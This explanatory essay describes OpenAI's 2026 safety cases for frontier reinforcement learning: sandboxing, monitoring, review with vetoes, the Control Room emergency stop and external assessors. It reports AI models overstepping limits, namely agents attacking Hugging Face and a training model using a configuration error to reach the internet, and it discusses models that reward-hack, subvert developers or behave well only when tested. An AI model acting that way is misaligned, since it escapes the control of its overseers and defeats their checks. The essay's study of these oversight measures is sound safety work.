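A check before release comes too late if the harm happens during training. A language model learning to use computers has to act on them, much as a robot has to drive during its trials. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs, meaning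 evidence that the model acts as its developers intend.

On 20 September a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of those models, so the halt and the cancelled release were separate decisions.

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a *safety case*, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but OpenAI calls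 them an aspiration for frontier AI. It concedes that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power will be hard because each new level of capability brings new behaviour.

The argument has to cover three layers of protection. Developers first repair training tasks that reward cheating, so the model is less likely to learn bad behaviour. They then confine the model to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and attack the sandbox to find holes. Finally, they monitor what the model does. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further work, to guard against models that behave well only in tests. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

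In the review procedure that the journalist 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone outside the team that wrote the safety case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, to which the team must reply. The head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If a new weakness later undermines the safety case, a prepared plan pauses every affected run. An urgent alert that nobody answers in time also pauses the run automatically.

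Requiring approval from all three reviewers makes false acceptances rarer but false rejections more common. Suppose each reviewer misses a serious flaw 20% of the time and wrongly objects to a sound case 10% of the time. If they judged independently, all three would miss the flaw only 0.8% of the time, but at least one would block a sound run 27% of the time. However, they read the same document and work for the same company, so they will tend to miss the same flaws, and the rate of false acceptance is probably much nearer to 20% than to 0.8%. The dissenting report is useful mainly because it might alert them to flaws they would all otherwise miss.

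A safety case also differs from the constraint oracles in the earlier sections in that a single approval covers every policy a training run produces, including policies that don't exist yet. Each update produces a new policy, and nobody reviews them one by one. The approval therefore has to rely on the sandbox and the monitoring to limit the damage if one of those policies turns out badly. This makes it closer to a check of the training setup than of any particular policy, so the finished model still needs its own check before release.

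### From proposal to practice

The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with its models cut off from the internet. By November, every research job in which a model acts as an agent needed an approved safety case. A central system called Control Room gives each job an identifier, and the software running the model needs permission from Control Room before producing output. When someone stops a job, the output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks all requests from frontier research until it is working again. Control Room is an emergency stop because it halts a whole job, whereas a shield judges single actions.

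OpenAI's November document extends the idea beyond training. A model now moves from research to internal use, and from internal use to the public, only after a safety review at each step. In research, the company relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet be confident in the model's behaviour. Once the model has wider access, the case for its safety depends more on how it behaves.

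Nearly everything known about these decisions comes from the company that made them. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left and said that AI firms are not "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He blamed the culture of racing from launch to launch rather than any missing rule. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. If Robinson is right, people applying a sound written procedure could still be under pressure to pass every case.

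Outside assessors could test that. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose assessments are meant to complement the safety cases. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, sets out Apollo's terms. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that the safeguards would detect a model that tried. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from them, but may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the access falls short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access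 as employees.

OpenAI has since proposed a similar test for all developers. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), published on 1 December, companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set level of capability. At the first level, the main question would be whether people can still monitor the models. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the requirement. It would set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' scores over time, but they come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.
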